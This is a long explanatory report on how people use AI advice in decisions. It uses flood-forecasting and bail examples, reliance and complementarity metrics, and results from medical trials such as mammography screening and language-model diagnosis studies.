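Suppose a model forecasts a river level of 2 metres without accounting for a jammed sluice gate, which the officer knows will add 0.8 metres. The officer should add 0.8 metres to the forecast. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend instead to average their own estimate with the model's, giving each a fixed weight whether or not they know anything useful that the model lacks. They call this naive advice weighting.

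In this example, the officer's own estimates are always 0.4 metres too low, and the officer gives equal weight to both forecasts.

| | Model | Officer alone | Average | Model plus the gate's effect | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gate jammed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

No fixed weight in the average would be right on both nights. On the ordinary night, the officer has nothing to add to the forecast and should use it unchanged, because averaging makes it worse. On the night when the gate jams, the officer knows the forecast is incomplete, and averaging keeps the estimate too close to it.

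When two estimates have independent errors, their average is often better than either one. Averaging also spares the officer from having to work out whether the model already accounts for the gate, which can be hard. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how much weight 69 people gave to advice over 32 rounds of forecasting. On average, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from an enterprise AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. Those average weights may be sensible overall but wrong for most individual forecasts.

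In Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's first experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's forecasts, and naively averaging the forecasts with their own estimates increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced errors by 25%. Another intervention reduced errors by 34% by encouraging people not to average, but to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Both remedies suit a flood office. The screen can list what the forecast includes, such as rainfall, upstream levels and scheduled gate openings, and then ask, "What do you know that is not on this list, and how much would it change the level?"

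The list also helps prevent correlation neglect, because it shows where the officer's information overlaps with the model's. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made this error and also tended to give the AI's information too little weight relative to their own (working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

### Advice from language models

A language model can put a recommendation, the reasons for it and several facts into one fluent paragraph. The reader may not be able to tell which sentences come from a reliable record, which are guesses and which are made up. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such text can be partly correct, so a person may need to accept some sentences and reject others.

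*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible errors in a model's answers. The 77 participants completed a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, with a search engine on screen that they could use to check the answers. People who let few errors through read the task carefully and looked for specific details. Those who let many through often skipped that first reading, copied whole paragraphs and returned repeatedly to the model, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it. These associations don't prove that making people read the task first would have helped them catch more errors.

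The same paper cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics when it had personal information about its opponents. It is unclear how much of that came from fluency, because the model could also tailor its arguments. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias among doctors, but found no study that tested this directly.

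*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research showing that people who use language models to find information notice inconsistent answers more readily than incorrect ones. A model that repeats the same mistake could therefore seem reliable. The paper also cites several studies in which expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance. That is an improvement only if reliance falls more for wrong advice than for right advice, and Fregosi and colleagues' low-confidence labels led people to reject plenty of right advice. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help an officer decide which sentence to doubt.

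Vasconcelos and colleagues' findings on effort suggest attaching the evidence and the uncertainty to each claim. Advice about the riverside road could read, "Under water by 9 pm, according to the 8.10 reading at the mill gauge. No data for the side streets." The officer can check the reading in seconds and knows to send someone to the side streets. The link must lead directly to the reading, because the officer probably won't read a citation that takes ten minutes to verify.

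### The choices with the best support

The experiments support some choices more strongly than others, and mostly under narrow conditions.

| Choice | Strength of the evidence | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Record the person's answer before showing advice | Randomised; a large gain when advice was misleading, but none when it was good | Trainee teachers and written scenarios, with half the advice wrong |
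| List the model's inputs and ask what is missing | Experiments with large reductions in error | Online demand forecasts by people who sometimes had private information |
| Show calibrated confidence | A large gain, but calibration was not separate from the confidence label | Logic puzzles that most people could not solve alone |
| Give explanations that are quick to check | Five studies with consistent results | Tasks whose answers people could verify |
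| Give feedback along with explanations | A comparison between studies, without random assignment | Mostly short, single sessions |

Listing the inputs is probably the best place to start, because it takes little effort and doesn't slow the officer down. Whether to ask officers for their own answer before showing them the advice depends on how often the advice is wrong in local use, which the organisation has to measure. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study had a strong adviser, and they did at least as well when they saw its advice first. A town with an unproven flood model is in a position closer to that of Yan's trainees, so its officers should commit to an answer before they see the advice, at least until the model has a track record.

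## Testing whether decisions improve

A track record shows how often a flood model is right, but not whether officers make better decisions with it. To find out, the town has to compare three arrangements on the same kind of case: the officer alone, the model alone, and the officer with the model's advice. The town needs the officer-alone results to tell whether the advice helps, and the model-alone results to tell whether involving the officer improves on the model.

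### Comparing the officer, the model and the pair

Suppose officers look at records from 100 past nights on many rivers and decide for each night whether to close a riverside road. They first decide alone, then see the model's advice and make a final decision.

| | Nights | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 72 |
| Only the model right | 16 | 10 |
| Only the officer right | 8 | 4 |
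| Neither right | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 |

Without advice, the officers are right on 80 nights, and the model by itself is right on 88. With the model's advice, the officers correctly switch to its answer on 10 of the 16 nights when only the model is right, and keep their own answer on 4 of the 8 nights when only they are right. This makes them right on 86 nights, which is better than they did without advice but worse than the model by itself. If they always knew which answer to believe, they would be right on 96.

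Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice makes this table possible, but it also changes how they use the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't include this first answer, and that people may anchor on it. If officers will see the advice immediately in practice, the town should instead show it on a random half of the cases and compare the two halves. The town doesn't need a third group to test the model alone, because it can record the model's advice on every case.

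A gap of two nights in 100 could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a true gap of that size between the pair and the model would take about 2,000 nights if both judged the same nights, or about 4,400 nights each if they judged different ones. The test would need even more nights if a few officers made all the decisions, because each officer's habits would affect many results.

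The town should also score the decisions by their losses, for example 10 for leaving a road open when it floods and 1 for closing it needlessly.

| | Nights right | Floods missed | Needless closures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 80 | 4 | 16 | 56 |
| Model alone | 88 | 6 | 6 | 66 |
| Officers with advice | 86 | 3 | 11 | 41 |

The model has the highest accuracy but also the highest loss. The pair has the lowest loss, and this would hold as long as a missed flood was more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless closure. But the comparison may be unfair to the model. If the model recommends closure only when the probability of a flood is above 50%, the town should lower that threshold to about 9%, which suits these losses, and score the model again.

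### How often people follow the advice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. About half used a pair of rates that separate good reliance from bad:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases on which people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right. Here it is 10/16, or 62.5%.
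- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases on which people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Here it is 4/8, or 50%.

With perfectly calibrated reliance, both rates would be 100%. Eight of the experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI.

In the road test, the officers and the model initially agree on 76 of the 100 nights, including those when both are wrong, since the question is yes-or-no. The officers follow the model on 14 of the other 24 nights, so the final agreement rate is 90%. Suppose a new screen design raises it to 94%. The pair's score rises from 86 to 90 if the model is right on the four additional nights, but falls to 82 if the officers' initial answers were right.

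Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas explain why the agreement rate says so little:

pair's accuracy = AI's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

To find how often the person and model are right together, take the number of nights the model is right, add the correct overrides and subtract the incorrect ones. Here that is 88 + 4 − 6 = 86 nights out of 100. The pair can beat the model only if more than half of the overrides are correct. When the model is right on 88 nights and the person agrees with it on 90, the pair could be right on anywhere from 78 to 98 nights, depending on how many of the 10 overrides are correct.

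Accuracy alone can mislead too. If an explanation persuaded the officers to accept every recommendation, their score would rise from 86 to 88, and the explanation would seem to have worked. But the officers would then contribute nothing, and they would keep following the model even after a gauge broke.

### Following advice on the wrong nights

Because the pair trails the model, a manager might tell the officers to trust it more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to check whether that would help. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the real one and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. Three scores matter:

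1. The baseline is the score from always choosing the same source, whichever is better. Here it is the model's 88.
2. The benchmark is the score from making the best choice on each case. If the information always reveals who is right, it is 96.
3. The third score is the best that the ideal decision-maker could do while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The officers followed the model on 14 of the 24 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker would pick 14 of the 16 nights when the model was right, and score 94.

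The gap between 96 and 94 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between 94 and 86 is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. The officers lose 2 nights by following the model slightly too rarely and 8 by following it on the wrong nights, so trusting it more would do little to reduce the discrimination loss.

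A benchmark of 96 is generous, because it may not be possible to tell from the available information whether the officers or the model is right. Suppose the only useful clue is whether the upstream gauge has iced up. On the 10 disagreements with an icy gauge, the officers are right on 6 and the model on 4. On the other 14, the officers are right on 2 and the model on 12. The best rule is to follow the officers when the gauge is icy and the model otherwise, which scores 72 + 6 + 12 = 90. This rule follows the model on 14 nights, as often as the real officers did. Their reliance loss is therefore zero, and the whole shortfall of 4 nights comes from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues calculate both a generous and a cautious benchmark to allow for this uncertainty.

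Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because the explanations led people to rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding complementarity, however well the advice was designed.

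In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore stop people from deferring too much without helping them recognise bad advice.

### When a pair can beat both of its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that, if people keep any answer they share with the AI, complementarity holds exactly when two conditions are met. People must be right more often than wrong when they override the AI, and the AI must be right more often than wrong when they switch to its answer. The officers make 10 good switches and 4 bad ones, so the pair beats the officers alone. But they make 4 good overrides and 6 bad ones, so the pair doesn't beat the model. The conditions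 follow almost directly from the definition of complementarity, but designers can use them to see which kind of disagreement to work on.

In data from seven clinical studies, Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in the three that met both conditions. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who seem to have overridden it too much. By the paper's counts, they kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, most of their overrides were wrong, and they rejected right advice at least five times as often as they accepted wrong advice. The paper calls this pattern a "dominance trap" and instead suggests that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

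These conditions can only be checked afterwards. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what people can be sure of in advance when they don't know how good the AI is. Suppose an officer knows only that the model's forecasts have at least some minimum correlation with the true river level. If the model's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the officer's, there is a rule guaranteed to beat the officer's own forecasts on average. For example, say the model usually forecasts 2.1 metres when the officer forecasts 2. If the officer forecasts 2 tonight and the model forecasts 2.5, the officer should raise their forecast by a small fraction of the extra 0.4 metres.

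If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the model is good enough, or the officer bad enough, to make up for it. Byun and Wilder found such a correlation between the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. A town can check its own records for a similar correlation. If the officers' and the model's errors in the road test were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 2.4 nights (20% × 12% × 100). They are both wrong on 4, so their errors are somewhat correlated.

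A test result may no longer hold after the AI is upgraded. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models the benefit of advice as the value of the information it adds minus a penalty for using it badly. When the person and the AI share a moderate amount of information, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a better one helps the person do better than either would alone. If the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually outperforms a person using its advice. The town should therefore repeat the test when it installs a new model.

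### Whether complementarity is the right target

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue against treating complementarity as the standard that systems must meet. An unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone. Nobody can achieve it with a perfect AI, even though a person who always deferred to that AI would make perfect decisions. Under the usual definition, a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, and the extra time and effort it took don't count. An overall gain can also hide worse decisions for some groups. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, alongside others such as evidence on training, monitoring and fairness.

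*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should aim for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, at least when people check AI systems for errors and harmful behaviour. People and AI make different mistakes, the paper argues, so using only one of them wastes information. If the pair only chooses between the person's answer and the AI's, the most it can gain over its better member is the share of cases that only the person gets right or the share that only the AI gets right, whichever is smaller. In the road test, that is 8 percentage points.

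Shi and colleagues measured these shares on 3,957 questions, using the majority answer of three people. People alone were right on 62.5% and the AI on 65.3%, but choosing the right source for each question would have given 78.0%. Neither form of assistance they tested came close to that. One showed people up to three possible answers with reasons. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on questions the AI got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was not a randomised trial, but it shows that average accuracy can stay stable while people correct fewer of the AI's errors.

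The right comparison depends on the town's options. If the law requires an officer to decide, the advice is worth having because it raises the officer's score from 80 to 86, even though the model alone scores higher. If the model could close roads by itself, the town needs a reason to involve an officer, and the lower loss from missed floods would be a good one. The town should aim for the lowest loss it can achieve with an acceptable amount of staff time. Complementarity is useful mainly as a sign that the officer and the model are both adding something.

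### When nobody learns what would have happened

A court that detains someone never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, while a town finds out whether a river flooded even if it closed the road. The court can therefore count the people it released wrongly, but not those it detained needlessly. Comparing the accuracy of decisions only among released people would be misleading, because a stricter judge releases a different group.

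In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that a randomised trial can still measure the improvement. Their example is bail, where a judge either releases a defendant without a deposit or demands cash bail. The judge decides every case, but sees an algorithm's recommendation in only a random half of them. The following numbers are hypothetical.

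| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 120 | 135 | +15 |
| Released, did not offend | 580 | 615 | +35 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 250 | −50 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, so both contain the same number of people, N, who would not offend if released without a deposit. The judge needlessly demands bail from N − 580 of them without advice and from N − 615 with it. Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one count from the other, so advice reduces needless bail demands by 35.

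Advice therefore causes 15 more wrongful releases and 35 fewer needless demands for bail. If each wrongful release counts as a loss of 1 and each needless demand for bail as a loss of b, the advice changes the total loss by 15 − 35b, which is an improvement if b is greater than about 0.43. An evaluator can publish that threshold and leave the value of b to public debate.

The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so a judge shouldn't tell defendants what the algorithm recommended. It also assumes that advice on one case doesn't influence the judge's decisions on others. If a judge learned patterns in the algorithm's recommendations and applied them to cases without advice, decisions in the two groups would be more alike than they should be. Each decision is evaluated by what the defendant would do if released without a deposit, so the method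 doesn't measure whether cash bail would have prevented an offence.

The algorithm alone is harder to evaluate because judges make every decision in the trial. When the algorithm recommends release and the judge demands bail, we can't observe what would have happened if the defendant had been released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible results for those cases, which gives a range for the algorithm's loss relative to the judge's. The range is narrow if such disagreements are rare. In interim data from their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, these disagreements made up 9% of cases where the judge received no advice and 7% of cases where the judge did. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would demand unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

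### How a test can exaggerate the benefit

Test designers often choose hard cases because easy ones show little about how people use advice. In the road test, an evaluator who dropped the 72 nights that both the officers and the model got right would report that advice raised accuracy from 29% to 50%. On all 100 nights, accuracy rose from 80% to 86%. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which the AI they used for screening scored below 70%. That makes sense for studying how people correct an AI, but it would overstate how often ordinary users need to correct one.

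The two reliance rates allow a rough adjustment to local conditions:

gain over the person alone = 62.5% × cases only the AI gets right − 50% × cases only the person gets right

In the test, this difference is 10 − 4 = 6. Suppose that on the town's own river, only the model is right on 10 nights in 100 and only the officers are right on 14. With the same habits, the difference would be 6.25 − 7 = −0.75, so the advice would make decisions slightly worse. This adjustment is rough because people may change their habits when they notice that the advice is often wrong.

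Participants in most experiments have little at stake. They were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the AI was simulated in seven. It is hard to predict how real officers would differ, because an officer who could face an inquiry might check the advice more carefully or might follow it to avoid blame. A test on archived nights can rule out a bad system cheaply, but the town still needs a trial with working officers before it relies on the result.

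Vendors may also present faster decisions as better ones. People decide fastest when they accept every recommendation, so decision time alone can't show whether they are using the model expertly. Saving time does matter when it changes the outcome, as when an earlier evacuation order gets people out before the roads flood, or when staff use the time for other work. An evaluator should count those effects in the loss and report the number of errors alongside the time.

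People's own skills can fade as they use a decision support system, which can make the system look more helpful while decisions get worse. Suppose officers score 80 alone and 86 with advice at launch. Three years later, after little practice at forecasting without advice, they score 72 alone and 83 with it. The apparent benefit has grown from 6 points to 11, but the town's decisions are worse, with scores down from 86 to 83. The town can detect this by keeping the launch scores and having officers work through some new cases without advice each year, as difficult as those at launch. This also gives officers practice for when the system fails.

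### Reading a claim that a system improves decisions

A vendor could truthfully say that officers in the road test made "30% fewer errors" with advice, because their errors fell from 20 to 14. The model alone made 40% fewer. Before accepting such a claim, a buyer should ask:

- **What was the comparison?** Look for the person alone and the AI alone, on cases that chance assigned or that everyone judged. A comparison with last year's results may reflect a milder winter.
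- **How many errors of each kind were there?** Ask for the raw counts and apply local losses to them. A percentage reduction can hide a rise in the more harmful kind.
- **What happened when the person and the AI disagreed?** The vendor should be able to say how many wrong answers the advice corrected and how many right answers it spoiled.
- **Were the cases ordinary?** Check how often the AI was wrong in the test and how often it is wrong locally.
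- **Who took part?** Results from students or paid online volunteers are weak evidence about experienced staff with real responsibilities.
- **Which outcomes are missing?** If the decision hides what would otherwise have happened, ask how the evaluator dealt with it.
- **How large is the uncertainty?** The interval should exclude not only zero but also any gain too small to justify the cost.
- **Does the result still apply?** Ask which version of the AI the evaluator tested, how long people had used it, and whether anyone has since measured how well they decide without it.

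## Results in experiments, medicine and public services

Few studies report all three scores that a buyer needs: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that do. These reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, errors and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' g. A positive number means that the person and the AI did better together. Berger and colleagues later re-examined the same 74 papers for the effects of feedback.

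| Person with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| the better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice improved people's decisions by a fair amount. On average, though, people with AI advice did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The exception was tasks on which people were better than the AI, where people with AI advice did better than either alone.

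One set of experiments in the sample used the same screen design, pool of participants and AI accuracy for several tasks. On bird photos, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The advice improved people's accuracy more on the reviews (14 points) than on the bird photos (9 points), but only the bird photos showed complementarity, meaning that people with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

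Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. A person who is better than the AI can ignore it and still match the better of the two, so any good use of its advice is a gain, whereas a person who is worse than the AI has to give up many of their own answers just to match it.

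By the paper's estimate, almost all of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system. The loss occurred mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). Where they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Explanations and confidence scores made no detectable difference on average.

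### Experiments with newer models

These experiments ended in mid-2023, and most tested AI far weaker than today's. Stronger AI should improve people's decisions more, but people should have less to add to what the AI can do alone. Newer experiments mostly fit this expectation.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then had software choose between the two answers based on how confident each side was. The software's choices were right 69.3% of the time, which is about four more questions than the AI alone. The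 study had almost no chance of distinguishing such a small gain from luck.

People could have contributed more, since they were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would have scored nearly 78%. The software couldn't identify those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

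Xu and colleagues also tested advice on the questions where the AI was least confident. Participants who saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI alone answered correctly, on which participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with the same kind of assistance. Average accuracy barely changed, and people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

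Another method broke each question into smaller ones and gave people those for which the AI had low confidence. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It didn't help with detecting deception, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, rather than whether a speaker was being deceptive.

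The participants were not experts. Specialists might have caught more of the AI's errors, especially in science, but a larger model would have made fewer errors.

### Breast cancer screening

Medicine has the largest trials, and the best of them tested a change in how many radiologists read each scan. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

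*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
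| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI also cut the number of readings by 44.2%, from 2,000 to about 1,100 for every 1,000 women.

The result for interval cancers is less certain than the table suggests. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. They narrowly succeeded, but did not show that AI lowers the rate.

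With about 53,000 women in each group (The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the exact sizes), the rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers that radiologists caught unusually early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so the women were treated unnecessarily. The improvement was in invasive cancers and not in cancers that had yet to spread from where they began, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the additional cancers would have caused harm.

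The trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested AI both with a radiologist and alone. According to the same review, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the AI read alone, radiologists still discussed the exams it flagged before recalling anyone.

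Results from routine use agree with those from the trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the German programme, in which two radiologists normally read each exam independently. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same number of women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after AI was introduced, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither country assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these gains.

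Hospitals that buy such a system today will usually get a later version than the one in the trial. *Performance across different versions* compared an older and a newer version of one model on the same past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so under the Swedish rule two radiologists would read more of those mammograms. But the upgrade made little difference for interval cancers, the ones that radiologists had missed. The share of these with the top score stayed at about 45%.

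### Chest X-rays and second opinions

Radiologists gained much less when researchers gave them AI predictions and left the rest of the job unchanged. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues had 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them.

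The average combined two opposite effects, because predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Radiologists could have avoided the harm by disregarding uncertain predictions, but they misjudged how much weight to give the AI, partly because of correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, hospitals should assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

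In a related experiment with 140 radiologists, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied who benefits from AI assistance. The AI did not consistently help the weakest or least experienced radiologists most, and neither years of practice nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would gain. The benefit depended much more on whether the AI was right about the case.

In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini examined how often clinicians followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. The study pooled six simulations with more than 300 clinicians, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. The clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was usually about 80% accurate, then made a final diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 28% of the time.

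The paper reports its results as odds. As approximate rates, clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in at most one case in five, but kept a wrong answer despite right advice in about two cases in three. They followed advice more often when it was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they followed too little of the good advice.

Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled results, or by 2 according to the paper's abstract. The gain was about 1 point for knee scans, where clinicians switched in 13% of disagreements with the AI, and 9 points for spinal X-rays, where they switched in 44%. This suggests that AI advice may help more when clinicians follow it more often, but only seven specialists read the spinal X-rays, and they read only 12 images. The spinal AI was also less accurate than the average specialist who used it, so an AI doesn't have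 to be more accurate than its users to help them.

Cabitza and colleagues also score "appropriate reliance" at 28%, but this figure sounds worse than it is. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as a success only if the clinician becomes more confident, so it can't count if the clinician was already certain.

*Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues in the same research group, analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, who agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time. This figure overstates their reliance on the AI, because much of the agreement came from cases where both had reached the same answer anyway. In the knee-scan study, clinicians were strongly attached to their first answers.

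Other experiments found the opposite problem. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, for example, followed wrong suggestions too often. The difference could arise because Cabitza and colleagues' clinicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while Dratsch and colleagues had first built up their radiologists' trust with a run of correct suggestions. Committing to an answer first also protected Yan's trainee teachers from misleading advice. Since the workflow can push doctors either way, it makes little sense to call doctors in general too trusting or too stubborn.

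### Language models that advise doctors

A language model can advise on open-ended questions, such as what might be causing a patient's symptoms and what to do next. Several randomised trials compare doctors given such advice with doctors using conventional resources. The table shows how many percentage points higher the doctors with AI advice scored in each trial.

| Trial | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
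|---|---|---|
| AMIE, difficult published cases (2025) | +7 | +15 |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment decisions (2025) | +6.5 | about +7 |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis (2026) | +7 to +10 | +12 |

AMIE is a Google model built for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians each listed possible diagnoses for a share of 302 difficult cases, first alone and then with either AMIE or ordinary search tools. Their lists included the right diagnosis 51.7% of the time with AMIE and 44.4% with search. When AMIE worked alone, its lists included the right diagnosis 59.1% of the time.

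In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases that asked what to do for the patient. Such questions often have no single right answer, so experts wrote a scoring guide. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

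The advice improved doctors' scores in all three trials, but doctors did not clearly beat the AI in any of them. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' results for cases where the AI is better than the person deciding. The gains are still useful where the law or common sense requires a doctor to decide.

These averages depend on the AI being right most of the time. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI critically. Doctors who saw only sound advice from the model scored about 85%, while those who saw advice with errors planted in half of the cases scored about 73%. The course evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice, though the trial didn't measure how much worse they would have done without it.

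*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied real patients rather than written cases, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. How patients said they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit such a clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so a study would have to be very large to detect an effect on recovery. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped to run the study.

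### What a doctor adds when the AI scores higher

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported new results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system the company had introduced the year before. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

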